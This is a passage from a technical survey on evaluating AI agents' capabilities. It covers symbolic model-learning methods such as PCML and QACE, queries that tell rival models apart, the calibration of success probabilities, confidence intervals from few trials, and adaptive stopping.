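The premise that the evaluator sees every possible outcome is hard to satisfy when some outcomes are rare. PCML runs each test 25 times. An outcome with a 5% probability has a 28% chance of never appearing in 25 runs, and one with a 1% probability has a 78% chance. If a hundred combinations of state and request each had one 5% outcome, the evaluator would need about 150 runs of each combination to have a 95% chance of seeing all hundred outcomes. Those 15,000 runs would take a lot of time and money with a physical robot.

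A vocabulary that lacks an important predicate causes a different error. Suppose the café robot picks up an item 90% of the time with a charged battery and never with a flat one, but the vocabulary has no predicate for battery charge. If the battery is charged in 80% of the tests, the estimated success rate is 72%. If it is charged only half the time in daily use, the success rate there is 45%. More runs under the same test conditions would only make the evaluator more certain of the 72%.

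The vocabularies in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities* leave out which way the player is facing. Some keystrokes work only in certain directions, but the omission doesn't affect the capabilities because the player can turn round first. The paper generalises this into a premise called local connectivity, which holds if the system can move between any two raw states that have the same abstract description. The premise fails for a robot with a flat battery far from its charger, because the robot cannot recharge itself.

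*SkillWrapper* (2025) tries to solve the vocabulary problem by inventing predicates as it learns. But it assumes that skills have no random outcomes and that the environment is fully observable, so it does not yet cover systems like the vacuum robot. It lists probabilistic rules among its directions for future work. Invented predicates are also useful only to users who can understand them.

PCML and QACE both assume full observation, meaning the abstraction function always returns the correct list of true statements. When states are grouped by their sets of outcomes, even one mistake can distort the predicted probabilities. Suppose a camera wrongly detects a clean spot in one of the ten runs without the vacuum and with the light on. That state then has the same set of outcomes as the two states with the vacuum, so all three join one group. The pooled success rate becomes 15 out of 30, and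 the model predicts a 50% chance of success with or without a vacuum.

Such mistakes are likely even with careful observers. The Toyota Research Institute's re-check of its robot runs found a 2.31% rate of disagreement. At that rate, 25 runs have a 44% chance of containing at least one mistake. A real but rare success has the same effect on the groups as a false one. An evaluator can reduce the damage by checking the recordings of any outcome that appears only once or twice from a starting state.

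The methods also rely on a simulator that can return to a chosen state. PCML repeats each test from the same starting state and often chooses its next starting state from those it has just reached. A software agent's operator can restore a saved copy of its environment, as long as the agent's memory is restored too. With a household robot, someone would have to drain the battery, carry the robot away from its charger and dirty the floor again 25 times. Verma and colleagues note that their method can work without a simulator where safety is not a concern, but they leave open the question of when it is safe to test a system directly in the real world.

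A model learned in a simulator may also be wrong about the real world. For example, if simulated carpets are smoother than real ones, rules that are accurate in the simulator may be wrong in a real house. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities* argues that asking developers for simulator access is reasonable because it lets outsiders assess a system without seeing its internal software. Someone would still need to check a sample of the rules against real runs.

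PCML's guarantees cover only the capabilities it has discovered. If the robot can open windows but never opened one or changed anything similar during the random exploration or the later tests, the model has no rule about windows. Agreement between the pessimistic and optimistic models is not evidence that the list of capabilities is complete.

### How long a pessimistic model becomes

The aim was a compact description, but a pessimistic model is compact only when the evaluator has seen nearly every relevant state. In the four-state example, the condition simplified to "has the vacuum" because the evaluator had tested the robot with the light both on and off. If the evaluator had tested only with the light on, the condition would have been "has the vacuum, and the light is on", even though the light might be irrelevant.

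The problem grows quickly with the number of facts. Suppose a robot can clean whenever it has the vacuum, and ten other facts about the house make no difference. The true condition has one statement and covers 1,024 states. An evaluator who has seen 50 random states from this set has a pessimistic condition with 50 entries, each specifying all eleven facts. Two entries can merge if they differ in only one fact, but only about a dozen pairs do, so roughly 40 entries would remain. Storing the condition as a decision diagram saves memory because entries share their common parts, but it doesn't make the condition much easier for a person to read.

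The finite set of observations that would make the two models agree can also be enormous, since thirty statements allow more than a billion combinations. Assuming that the system is simple is not enough to avoid the problem. The limit that Wu and colleagues proved for claims about every case applies even to systems known to be Boolean circuits of limited size, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not". QACE needs far fewer tests because its assumption about conjunctions is much more restrictive.

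A coarse vocabulary, such as the quarters of the grid, can keep PCML manageable, but it is more likely to combine situations in which the system behaves differently. The 80% success rate for fetching the key from the north-west corner is an average over the squares in that quarter, weighted by how often the agent started from each one. Finer predicates could reveal such differences, but they would also add states to test and lengthen the list of conditions.

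An evaluator who needs a readable condition could look for a short one between the pessimistic and optimistic conditions. It would cover every state in which the evaluator has seen the rule's outcomes and no state in which the system behaved differently. For the robot with ten irrelevant facts, "has the vacuum" would qualify after a few dozen tests. This condition is a guess about the untested states, so the evaluator should publish the number of tested states next to it.

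Bramblett and colleagues use the pessimistic model as their final result because it is safer for untried states. This is true when the user wants to know whether the robot can be relied on to do a job, but less so for side effects. In the four-state example, the pessimistic model has no rule for a robot without a vacuum in the dark, so it does not predict that the battery may go flat. The optimistic model includes that possibility, so it is the more cautious choice for a user worried about damage.

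## Probes that tell rival symbolic models apart

Two sets of rules can fit every recorded run of a system and still disagree about situations nobody has tried. In the four-state example, the evaluator could decide between them by starting the robot in the dark without its vacuum. Often the evaluator cannot set up the decisive situation directly, so the system has to reach it by carrying out other orders first. A distinguishing query is a policy (a rule for which order to give in each state) for which two candidate models predict different results, so the observed result counts against at least one of them.

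Verma and colleagues use this yes-or-no test instead of information gain because there are far too many possible policies to calculate the gain from each. There are also too many candidate models to list. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava developed the approach in *Asking the Right Questions* (2019) for systems whose actions have fixed results. They calculated that just two actions and five true-or-false statements allow 7¹⁰ models, or about 280 million.

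### A query in two steps

Suppose an evaluator knows that when the café robot's battery is charged, trying to pick up a can has a 70% chance of succeeding, a 20% chance of leaving the battery flat, and a 10% chance of changing nothing. The evaluator doesn't know whether the robot needs the charge. One candidate model requires a charged battery, while in the other the battery makes no difference, so the robot is just as likely to pick up the can when the battery is flat.

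The robot starts next to the can with a charged battery. A single order to pick up the can cannot distinguish the two models, because both predict the same three results. A better policy repeats the order if the robot's hand is still empty. In 20% of runs the first order drains the battery, and the second order then tests the models in the situation where their predictions differ.

| State at the end | If charge is required | If charge is irrelevant |
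|---|---|---|
| Can in hand, battery charged | 77% | 77% |
| Can in hand, battery flat | 0% | 14% |
| Can on table, battery flat | 22% | 8% |
| Can on table, battery charged | 1% | 1% |

If the robot ever picks up the can while its battery is flat, then picking up the can does not require charge. When charge is irrelevant, 25 runs have a 98% chance of producing this result at least once. When charge is required, the evaluator has to infer this from repeated failures, because a robot with a flat battery would leave the can on the table 30% of the time even if charge were irrelevant. Five such failures in a row would then have a probability of only 0.2%. QACE assumes that the evaluator can see whether the system was able to carry out an order at all, in which case one order that it could not carry out is enough to show that charge is required.

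Most runs of this policy are wasted, because the robot picks up the can before its battery runs down. The evaluator could instead have the robot put the can down and try again until the battery is flat, which would take five attempts on average.

### How QACE finds its queries

QACE decides, one choice at a time, whether and how a predicate appears in either the condition or the effects of a capability. For each choice, it creates three candidate models that differ only in that choice: one with the predicate true, one with it false and one without it.

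Verma and colleagues illustrate this with an order to move, which works only if the robot has charge and is at the starting place. QACE starts from a state in which the order works. The battery is charged in that state, so this rules out the candidate that requires a flat battery. QACE then gives the order with a flat battery. The order fails, which rules out the candidate that ignores the battery. QACE adds "has charge" to the condition and turns to the robot's location.

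With two capabilities and five statements, there are 20 combinations of statement and place. QACE has to eliminate two candidates for each combination, or 40 in total. Each elimination rules out every complete model that contains the rejected candidate, so QACE never has to list the 280 million complete models.

To find a query, QACE merges two candidate models into one planning problem, in which each model has its own copy of every statement about the world. An order is available if at least one model's condition for it holds. If both conditions hold, the order updates each copy according to its model. If only one holds, the planner has reached its goal, because the order can work in one model but not in the other. The planner also reaches its goal if a statement becomes true in one copy and false in the other.

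This is a non-deterministic planning problem: an order can have several possible outcomes, and the planner ignores their probabilities. QACE can therefore use existing planning software for the search. In the café example, the planner could find the policy of picking up the can and putting it down until the battery is flat, then ordering one more pick-up.

Verma and colleagues sketch a proof that the planner can always find a policy guaranteed to reach a state where the candidates disagree. They take for granted that some policy can reach such a state. If nothing the robot does drains its battery, no sequence of orders will test whether it needs the charge, so the evaluator has to start it with a flat battery. If the battery drains only by chance, a policy may need many attempts.

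The search also works poorly at the start, when the partial model contains few effects to plan with. QACE therefore explores using the capabilities whose conditions it has already learned, and collects states from which to start later queries. If the system cannot carry out an earlier order in a policy, the run eliminates neither candidate, and QACE tries again from another state.

QACE runs each policy five times. Every capability appears in at least two queries per predicate, so with the café robot's five predicates, each capability gets at least 50 runs. After QACE settles the conditions and possible effects, it estimates the probability of each effect as the fraction of recorded runs in which that effect occurred.

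Because QACE never reconsiders an eliminated candidate, one recording mistake can permanently remove the correct one. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* avoids this by giving every hypothesis a weight and reducing it after each wrong prediction. It then chooses actions on which the weighted hypotheses disagree most. The researchers tested this on a real robot arm whose perception and movement errors affected about 5% of observations. After 250 actions, the learned model solved all 15 test tasks, while two methods without such weighting solved none of the ten block-stacking tasks. The method learns primitive actions with fixed effects, so it cannot replace QACE, but QACE could use the same weighting.

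### How PCML finds its queries

PCML searches for policies on which its pessimistic model (only what the evaluator has seen) and its optimistic model (everything not yet ruled out) make different predictions. Bramblett and colleagues treat this search as a Markov decision process, in which a planner chooses a series of actions to maximise total reward. Each position in the process is a pair of probability distributions, one from each model, over the states the system might now be in. Both distributions start with all their probability on the same state. Each order given to the system updates both, and the reward is the distance between them.

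PCML-E, the exact version, uses the total variation distance:

distance = ½ · Σ |P₁(s) − P₂(s)|,

where P₁(s) and P₂(s) are the two models' probabilities for state s. In the café example the distance is 0 after one order, because the predictions are identical. After the second order it is ½ × (0.14 + 0.14) = 0.14.

A program cannot try every sequence of orders, so PCML uses Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising sequences but keeps returning to neglected ones. At each position it chooses the order with the highest value of

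Q + √2 · √(ln N / n),

where Q is the estimated reward from that order, N is the number of visits to the position and n is the number of times the search has tried the order there. Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried one order 80 times, with an estimated reward of 0.30, and another 20 times, with an estimated reward of 0.20. Their scores are 0.64 and 0.88, so it tries the neglected order next. PCML repeats this 1,000 times before settling on a query.

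Keeping exact distributions can take a lot of computation. If every order has three possible outcomes, ten orders can lead to as many as 59,049 states. PCML-E saves memory by storing each state as a string of bits and leaving out impossible states, but the number of possible states can still grow quickly.

PCML-S, the sampled version, follows one possible state at a time. If the system reaches a state that only one model allows, the evaluator can reject the other model, so PCML-S continues the search only from states that both models allow. Its reward is the chance of reaching a state that only one model allows, averaged over the two models. In the café example, the only such state is the robot holding the can with a flat battery. This state has probability 0.14 in one model and 0 in the other, so the reward is 0.07.

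This reward does not reflect differences in how probable the models consider an outcome. If one model gave an outcome a 99% chance and the other gave it 1%, PCML-S would register no difference, while PCML-E would measure a distance of at least 0.98. This is tolerable for finding new kinds of outcome, which is PCML's main aim, but it makes PCML-S poorly suited to resolving differences in probabilities.

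Both versions rebuild the two models after each query's 25 runs. When choosing the next starting state, they favour states with fewer recorded visits. They can stop after 20 consecutive queries produce nothing new.

### QACE against goal babbling

Verma and colleagues tested QACE on five simulated agents. One was the café robot, whose software plans both its tasks and its movements. The others were a warehouse robot, a driving agent, a first responder robot and an elevator controller, all adapted from planning competitions. The agents ranged in size from the driving agent, with four predicates and two capabilities, to the first responder robot, with 13 predicates and ten capabilities. QACE learned each agent's rules from one problem with at most seven objects, and the researchers tested them on problems with twice as many.

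The baseline was goal-literal babbling, from *GLIB* (Chitnis, Silver and colleagues, 2020). It gives the agent a random goal that has never been true before, such as holding the blue block, and plans towards it with the rules learned so far. A failed plan exposes a mistake in the rules. GLIB-G sets goals about particular objects, while GLIB-L sets goals about any object that fits a description.

The comparison covers four agents, with 30 runs per method and a four-hour limit, because the café robot's software was incompatible with the baseline. The researchers took 3,500 real transitions and counted how often a prediction sampled from the learned model differed from the actual outcome. Even a perfect model would be wrong 46% of the time on this measure for the café robot's outcomes, which have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. QACE's models had an error of about zero for all five agents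 by the usual variational distance, which compares probabilities directly.

QACE reached the error where GLIB-G levelled off with at most 4% of the samples GLIB-G needed. It also finished learning much sooner on three of the four agents. GLIB-G often got stuck after learning a wrong rule, because it kept generating the same plan. GLIB-L spent so long choosing goals for the more complex agents that it ran out of time after a few samples.

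The baseline did slightly better on the warehouse robot in the time available. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the robot having only two capabilities, one of which always has the same result. But their appendix lists four (stack, unstack, pick and place). Their explanation fits the driving agent, which can only move and change a tyre, and changing a tyre always works. The exception on the warehouse robot therefore still lacks a convincing explanation.

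The baseline outperformed several earlier exploration methods in Chitnis and colleagues' own experiments, and they proved that under mild assumptions it eventually finds the true model. But *Guided Exploration for Efficient Relational Model Learning* (Feng, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) found that its performance fell sharply with even modest increases in complexity. In that paper's large baking simulation, an agent could have up to 2,523 actions to choose from, and pursuing random goals was seldom useful. This weakness probably explains part of QACE's lead on the bigger agents.

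QACE also had favourable test conditions. Four of the five agents came from planning problems whose true rules have the same form as the rules QACE learns, and none of the five was a language model. The near-zero errors are good evidence that the search works when its assumptions hold, but weak evidence about agents with less regular behaviour.

### PCML against random probing

Bramblett and colleagues included agents that do not follow written rules. For comparison, they kept the rule-learning procedure but replaced the chosen policy with a random sequence of 30 orders, which the agent also carried out repeatedly from the same start. The table shows the main results, measured by variational distance.

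| Agent | Simulated world | Comparison with random probing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | MiniGrid, a 7 × 7 grid with a key, locked doors and lava | About 60% lower distance with PCML-S |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SayCan, a robot arm with four blocks and a cup | About 20% lower distance with PCML-S |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | Overcooked, a kitchen | 60% lower distance with PCML-E |
| LAO*, a planning program | Blocksworld, where the agent stacks blocks | Random probing needed 19 times as many executions to reach the same distance |

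Bramblett and colleagues repeated the learning process five times for MiniGrid, SayCan and Overcooked, and ten times for the other problems. To score a model, they gave the real agent a thousand new series of 10 to 30 orders and compared the results with the model's predictions. The distance between the two was usually lowest for PCML-S, which they attribute to policies that can respond to what has happened so far. In the kitchen problem, possible states seldom recurred in the search, so sampling saved little computation and PCML-E did better.

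Random probing looked competitive at first on Blocksworld, because almost any order produces something new when the record is nearly empty. It fell further behind once the remaining unseen results required several particular orders in a row. Suppose an agent has ten possible orders and only one sequence of four leads to a new situation. A random series has a one in 10,000 chance of starting with that sequence, while a planner with the right partial model can give the four orders deliberately. In First Responders, a simulation of emergency work, PCML also consistently found sequences that random probing missed.

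The percentages are relative, so a 60% reduction could be a fall from 0.5 to 0.2 or from 0.05 to 0.02, and only the second would give a user accurate probabilities. Before scoring, the researchers also dropped every rule under which the order never achieved its aim and every capability that the agent had never achieved. The scores therefore measure how well PCML predicts results where an order sometimes works, but not how well it identifies situations where the order always fails.

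### What the learned models revealed

The SayCan agent put the green block on the yellow one in about 6% of tries. In 40% it picked up the entire tower, and in many others it unstacked blocks or knocked them down, so a failed attempt may ruin a tower that the user wanted to keep. The camera software was partly responsible for the failures, because it often mistook the yellow block for the green one when they were close together.

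When told to go to the north-west quarter of the grid, the GPT-4.1-mini agent got there in 10% of tries. On the way it tended to pick up a key and open a door it did not need. When told to fetch the key, it did well from the north-west but failed when it started nearby (see the first section).

Because of that pattern, Bramblett and colleagues use separate rules for particular objects and places, which require many more tests than general rules. Four blocks make 12 ordered pairs, so an evaluator checking whether an arm can put any block on any other needs 12 rules instead of one. With separate rules, results for one pair provide no evidence about the others.

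QACE could use general rules because its agents treated similar objects alike. An evaluator of a language-model agent could check for this by learning a general rule from some objects and testing it on the rest. If the rule's predictions hold, it makes most of the tests unnecessary. If they fail only for certain colours or places, the evaluator can add those to the rule as conditions.

### How far the results reach

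All the worlds in these experiments were small. The smallest block world had three blocks, which can be arranged on a table in 13 ways, while ten blocks can be arranged in nearly 59 million. PCML plans its queries well enough to skip many uninformative orders, but nobody has shown that it can find the important ones in a world that large.

The language models were also small or old by late-2026 standards. Corrêa (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that GPT-5 performed about as well as leading classical planners on newly written planning tasks, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive with the best of them even when the task descriptions used meaningless names. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in a hard Blocksworld set, while two classical planners solved 22 and 13 within five minutes. An agent built on such a model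 might be easier to steer into a chosen state, but it would probably fail less often at the tasks PCML used, so its failures would take more runs to find.

PCML was compared only with random probing, which is a weak baseline. This baseline was also inefficient because it repeated each random sequence from the same start. Using a new sequence for every run, with the same budget, would probably reach more states, though it would give less precise probabilities for each one. A better comparison would be a simple rule, such as giving the agent the order it has tried least often in its current state. If PCML beat that rule by a wide margin, the gain would have to come from comparing the two models and not just from avoiding repetition.

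PCML's advantage was smallest with very erratic agents. If a query needs three orders to go as planned and each has a 40% chance, it reaches its target in only 6% of runs. Random orders also lead an erratic agent into many different states. This fits the modest 20% improvement on SayCan. An agent built on Phi-4, a small model that worked from pictures of three blocks, was similarly erratic. With that agent, PCML learned faster at first but then levelled off. The same happened with a planner controlling elevators, which PCML could seldom steer into an informative state. PCML's queries are designed to find new results, so once it has found everything the agent does, further queries do little to refine the probabilities.

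Even an accurate model of behaviour can mislead a user about what the agent can do. When told to place block A, the LAO* agent always put it on block C if C was clear, and otherwise on B. It had several equally good plans and always broke the tie the same way, but a user who reads only the model's rule could conclude that the agent cannot put A on B while C is clear. Bramblett and colleagues leave open the general problem of distinguishing such preferences from real limits.

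An evaluator can often tell them apart by changing the request so that the preferred result no longer satisfies it. If the order is "put A on B" and the agent obeys while C is clear, its earlier choice was a preference. The same approach works for unnecessary side effects. The evaluator can test whether the grid agent needs the key to reach the north-west quarter by removing the key and giving the same order. If the agent still arrives about 10% of the time, it was picking up the key out of habit.

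## Whether the estimated probabilities can be trusted

A user who reads that an order has a 70% chance of success will plan around that number, whichever kind of capability model produced it. Calibration is how closely such probabilities match observed frequencies. Coverage is how often a method's intervals contain the true value. If a method's 95% intervals contain the true success rate only 80% of the time, the method is overconfident, even if its estimates are right on average.

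### Calibration, ranking and the Brier score

Calibration and coverage describe the capability model, whereas accuracy here means how often the system itself succeeds. For example, a robot that drops nearly every object it picks up can have a perfectly calibrated capability model. Calibration also differs from ranking, which AUROC measures, because a model can rank tasks correctly from least to most likely to succeed and still get every probability wrong.

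Suppose a robot handles plates successfully 90% of the time and glasses 50% of the time, and its jobs are split evenly between the two. The table compares three capability models of this robot.

| Capability model | Plates | Glasses | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| True rates | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
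| Exaggerated | 100% | 20% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

If a robot succeeds at 70% of its jobs, predicting a 70% chance of success for every job is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which jobs to give it. Similarly, an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the true success rate but doesn't help with that decision.

The Brier score penalises both faults. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

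Brier score = calibration error − resolution + r(1 − r).

The calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the success rate on the tasks given that probability. Resolution is the average squared gap between those success rates and the overall rate r. It improves the score of a model that separates easy tasks from hard ones. The last term, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, is the score of a model that always predicts r.

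The exaggerated model ranks the jobs as well as the true rates do, but its Brier score is worse than the average-only model's. Even the true rates score 0.17, because the robot's results are partly random. The average-only model would score about 0.05 on a robot that succeeds 95% of the time on every job, so Brier scores can be compared only between models tested on the same system and the same tasks.

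### The system's confidence in its own answers

An evaluator might use a language model's stated confidence as a capability model. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two standards for judging that confidence. In response calibration, the confidence should match whether one particular answer is correct. In capability calibration, it should match the model's expected accuracy, which is the share of correct answers the model would give if it answered the same question repeatedly.

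The probability that a model will answer a question correctly describes a capability, whereas confidence in one particular answer does not. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and has just given a wrong answer, the ideal confidence in that answer is 0%, but the ideal prediction for the question is still 60%.

Yang and colleagues prove that the Brier score against expected accuracy equals the average score against single answers minus the average variance of correctness. For the robot, that variance is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5)/2 = 0.17. Subtracting it leaves the error that a better capability model could remove, which is 0 for the true rates, 0.04 for the average and 0.05 for the exaggerated model.

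The researchers tested three open language models on seven sets of questions, with 100 answers to each question. One task was to predict the chance that at least one of 64 answers to a mathematics problem would be correct. For Qwen3-8B, predictions based on knowing for certain whether a single answer was correct had a mean squared error of 0.154. A predictor trained on expected accuracy had an error of 0.013, but it reads the model's internal state, which an outside evaluator can't see.

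An outside evaluator can instead ask the model for the probability that it will answer a question correctly. These self-predictions varied widely in quality. On a set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.019 against its expected accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen3-8B scored 0.467, which is worse than the 0.311 scored by random numbers between 0 and 1. Qwen3-8B answered about 3% of these questions correctly but gave far higher probabilities of success.

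Isotonic regression then corrected the stated confidences, using results on training questions to map each confidence to an observed success rate without reversing the order of any two. Qwen3-8B's score on SimpleQA fell to 0.027 (lower is better), but predicting 3.1% for every question would have scored at most 0.030. The corrected confidences may therefore convey little more than the average success rate. The paper's baseline, a uniform random guess, is too easy to beat when nearly every answer is wrong.

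### Intervals from few trials

The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. With few trials and a true rate near 0 or 1, the average can take only a few values and its distribution is lopsided. The evaluator also estimates the standard error from the same few results, so a lucky run of successes makes the estimate too high and also makes it look more precise than it is.

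Suppose a robot with a true success rate of 95% gets ten trials. It has a 60% chance of succeeding in all ten, in which case the textbook 95% interval shrinks to the single point 100% and excludes the true rate. Overall, this interval contains the true rate only 40% of the time, although it is meant to do so 95% of the time. The Bayesian interval with a uniform prior and the Wilson interval each contain it 91% of the time, and the exact interval does so 99% of the time.

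The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, is computed from the true binomial probabilities. It includes every success rate at which there is at least a 2.5% probability of a record as good as the observed one or better, and at least a 2.5% probability of one as bad or worse. This guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate but makes the intervals wider. The Bayesian interval has exactly 95% coverage on average over true rates drawn from the prior, so its coverage can be somewhat below 95% at some rates and above 95% at others.

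Bowyer and colleagues used simulation to measure how often different kinds of 95% interval contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates from a uniform distribution and generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the textbook intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%. If all ten results are successes, for example, every resample is too, so the interval has zero width. The Bayesian and Wilson intervals stayed close to 95% at every size, and the exact interval was wider than necessary.

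The simulation favoured the Bayesian method, because the true rates were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with systems that were mostly strong or mostly weak. The Bayesian intervals' coverage was generally at least as good as that of the textbook intervals, and often better.

When tasks come in groups, the standard error has to account for differences between the groups. Suppose an evaluator tests a robot ten times in each of five kitchens. The success rate averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 20 points between kitchens. The standard error for the average over kitchens in general is about 11 points, whereas fifty independent trials would give 6.5. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group gave intervals that contained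 the true value as often as they should at all sample sizes. A common correction to the textbook standard error still gave inaccurate intervals in small samples.

### Outcomes that nobody has seen

If an outcome has probability q, the chance of never seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives an upper 95% bound:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The bound is about 11% after 25 trials without the outcome and about 45% after five. To be assured that an outcome's probability is below 1%, a user needs about 300 trials without seeing it. With a uniform prior on q, the Bayesian bounds are slightly lower, at just under 11% after 25 trials and 39% after five.

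Both symbolic methods use the observed share of runs as the probability, so an outcome that never occurred gets a probability of zero. Suppose a rule rests on a single query, and no glass broke in any of its runs. That result is compatible with a glass breaking in one run out of nine if there were 25 runs, as Bramblett and colleagues use in PCML, and in nearly half of runs if there were five, as Verma and colleagues use in QACE.

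QACE usually has more evidence than this. If it pools 50 runs of a capability, the bound falls to 6%. But pooling helps only if the rule holds equally well for all the starting states. A state that appeared in one query may still have been tested in only five runs.

The estimated probabilities of observed outcomes are uncertain too. An outcome seen in six of 25 runs has a 95% Wilson interval from 11% to 43%, and one seen in one of five runs has an interval from 4% to 62%. The evaluator can add these intervals to a learned rule without running the system again, because the counts are already in the record.

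The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to rules with more than two outcomes. In its simplest form, it adds one imaginary run to each possible outcome. Suppose the vacuum robot's three known outcomes occurred 12, 7 and 6 times in 25 runs. If the evaluator adds a fourth category, "anything else", the estimates become 13/29, 8/29, 7/29 and 1/29, so an unforeseen result gets a probability of about 3% instead of zero.

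The estimated probabilities depend heavily on the choice of categories. Ten true-or-false statements allow 1,024 possible end states. If each got its own imaginary run, the states nobody has seen would receive 97% of the probability. With only 25 real runs, one shared category for all unseen states is a much more sensible default.

PCML's grouping of states adds another source of error. Suppose two starting states have the same 5% risk of failure and the evaluator runs each 25 times. There is a 40% chance that failures appear in only one of them. PCML then puts the states in separate groups and estimates the risk as zero for one and 7%, on average, for the other. An interval calculated within each group does not account for the use of the same results to form the groups.

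The variational distance does not show such omissions clearly. If an order breaks a glass 5% of the time and the learned rule gives breakage zero probability, the distance is only 0.05. Users who care about rare damage also need the upper bound.

### Why adaptive choice can leave the posterior valid

An evaluator who picks each probe in the light of earlier results might seem to be biasing the estimate. Under two premises, a Bayesian posterior needs no correction. Write θ for a candidate capability model. The probability of the whole record is a product of two kinds of factor:

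P(choice of probe | earlier record) × P(result | probe, θ), multiplied over all the probes.

If the evaluator's choices, including when to stop, depend only on the recorded data, the likelihood factors for those choices are the same for every θ. They therefore cancel when the evaluator normalizes the posterior.

For example, suppose 1,000 strong robots succeed 80% of the time and 1,000 weak ones succeed 40% of the time. An evaluator tests each robot once and runs a second trial only if the first fails.

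| Record | Strong robots | Weak robots | Share that are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 800 | 400 | 67% |
| Failure, success | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| Failure, failure | 40 | 360 | 10% |

Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the same three percentages, although the evaluator stopped early after good news. The robots' own observed success rates are biased, averaging 88% for the strong robots and 52% for the weak ones. (Dividing total successes by total trials over many robots of one kind would remove nearly all of this bias.)

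When the posterior odds are three to one for a hypothesis, the hypothesis is true three times as often as its rival, whatever rule the evaluator used to decide when to stop collecting data. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) discusses this property, which it traces to the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder. The property holds only if the priors don't depend on when the evaluator stops, and several standard default priors do.

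Choices that depend on unrecorded information break the first premise. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time with a clean camera and 30% of the time with a dirty one, and the camera is dirty half the time. An operator who postpones every trial with a dirty camera will record a success rate of about 90%, but the owner will get 60%. Recording the camera's state and including it in the model would fix this.

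The second premise is that the model is right, including its prior, its formula for the results and its assumption that the system stays the same. If only 10% of the robots had been strong, 18% of those that passed their first trial would be strong, not 67%. More trials would reduce the influence of this bad prior, but a rule that stops testing early prevents those trials.

The guarantee also holds only on average over systems drawn from the prior. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) tested calibration at particular true values instead. The stated odds were somewhat wrong when the sample size was fixed, and much further off when the evaluator used those odds to decide when to stop. This is a serious objection because an outside evaluator usually has one particular system to assess. The best answer is a prior based on similar systems, but only if those systems really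 are similar.

### How precision can mislead

A stopping rule based on reported precision can end testing too early when the reported precision is wrong. Suppose an evaluator stops once there are at least five trials and the textbook standard error is below five percentage points. A robot with a true success rate of 80% has a 33% chance of succeeding in all of the first five trials. The standard error is then zero, so the evaluator stops and reports a success rate of 100%. For this robot, the procedure's confidence intervals therefore contain the true success rate at most 67% of the time.

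With a uniform prior, the posterior standard deviation after five successes is 12 points, so a Bayesian evaluator with the same threshold would continue. It would still run fewer trials on systems with unusually good or bad records. If the threshold is ten points, it stops after seven straight successes but needs 22 trials when half of them fail. This is harmless on average if the prior is right, but harmful if the prior exaggerates how common extreme systems are.

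A wrong formula causes larger errors. When the adaptive loop started with arithmetic, it estimated an ability of about −1.8 for the system that is bad at easy arithmetic and good at hard law. If the evaluator stops at a standard error of 0.3, the resulting 95% interval for the system's success rate on law questions runs from 3% to 10%, although the true rate is 90%.

Stopping an evaluation based on the model's own confidence can still work. When Balkır and colleagues set their ranker to stop at 95% confidence in the order of two systems, its confident orderings agreed with the full-benchmark ranking 99% of the time. This is good evidence for their ranker on the five sets of tasks they used, but it doesn't show whether the individual ability estimates have the right coverage, because two estimates can both be wrong and still be in the right order.

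### Ways to check a capability model

The most direct check is to test the estimates on probes that are drawn at random from the tasks the user cares about and are not used to fit the model or choose the other probes. Wu and colleagues point out that this test is valid without any assumption about how the system works, as long as the draws are independent and random. The same test works for a symbolic model, a Gaussian process or an expert's guess.

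This validity extends only to the mix of tasks from which the probes came. A model that is calibrated in the couple's kitchen may be badly overconfident in another house. Wu and colleagues show when one set of tests can serve several environments, with importance weights to correct for the differences. The number of tests grows with

(1 + V) · log(m)/ε²,

where m is the number of environments, ε is the permitted error, and V measures how far the environments are from a single shared mix of tasks. V is zero if all the environments have the same mix, and m − 1 if they have no tasks in common. For ten households, total separation therefore makes the requirement ten times as large as complete overlap does.

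A second way to check a method is to run it on simulated systems whose capabilities the researchers know, as in the recovery test on synthetic agents. Bowyer and colleagues used simulations in the same way to check interval coverage. Only simulation can provide thousands of repetitions with known answers. Researchers can also test what happens when the fitted formula is wrong by generating results from a different formula, such as one with two separate abilities, and fitting the usual formula to them.

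In a posterior predictive check, the evaluator simulates records from the fitted model and looks for features of the real record that almost never appear in the simulated ones. For the system with arithmetic and legal questions, a Rasch model fitted to the total score predicts 82% on arithmetic and 38% on law. With ten questions of each kind, these scores would have standard deviations of about 12 and 15 percentage points. The observed scores of 30% and 90% are both more than three standard deviations from the predictions, so twenty questions are enough to detect the problem. The evaluator has to check the two subjects separately, though, because the model fits the total score perfectly.

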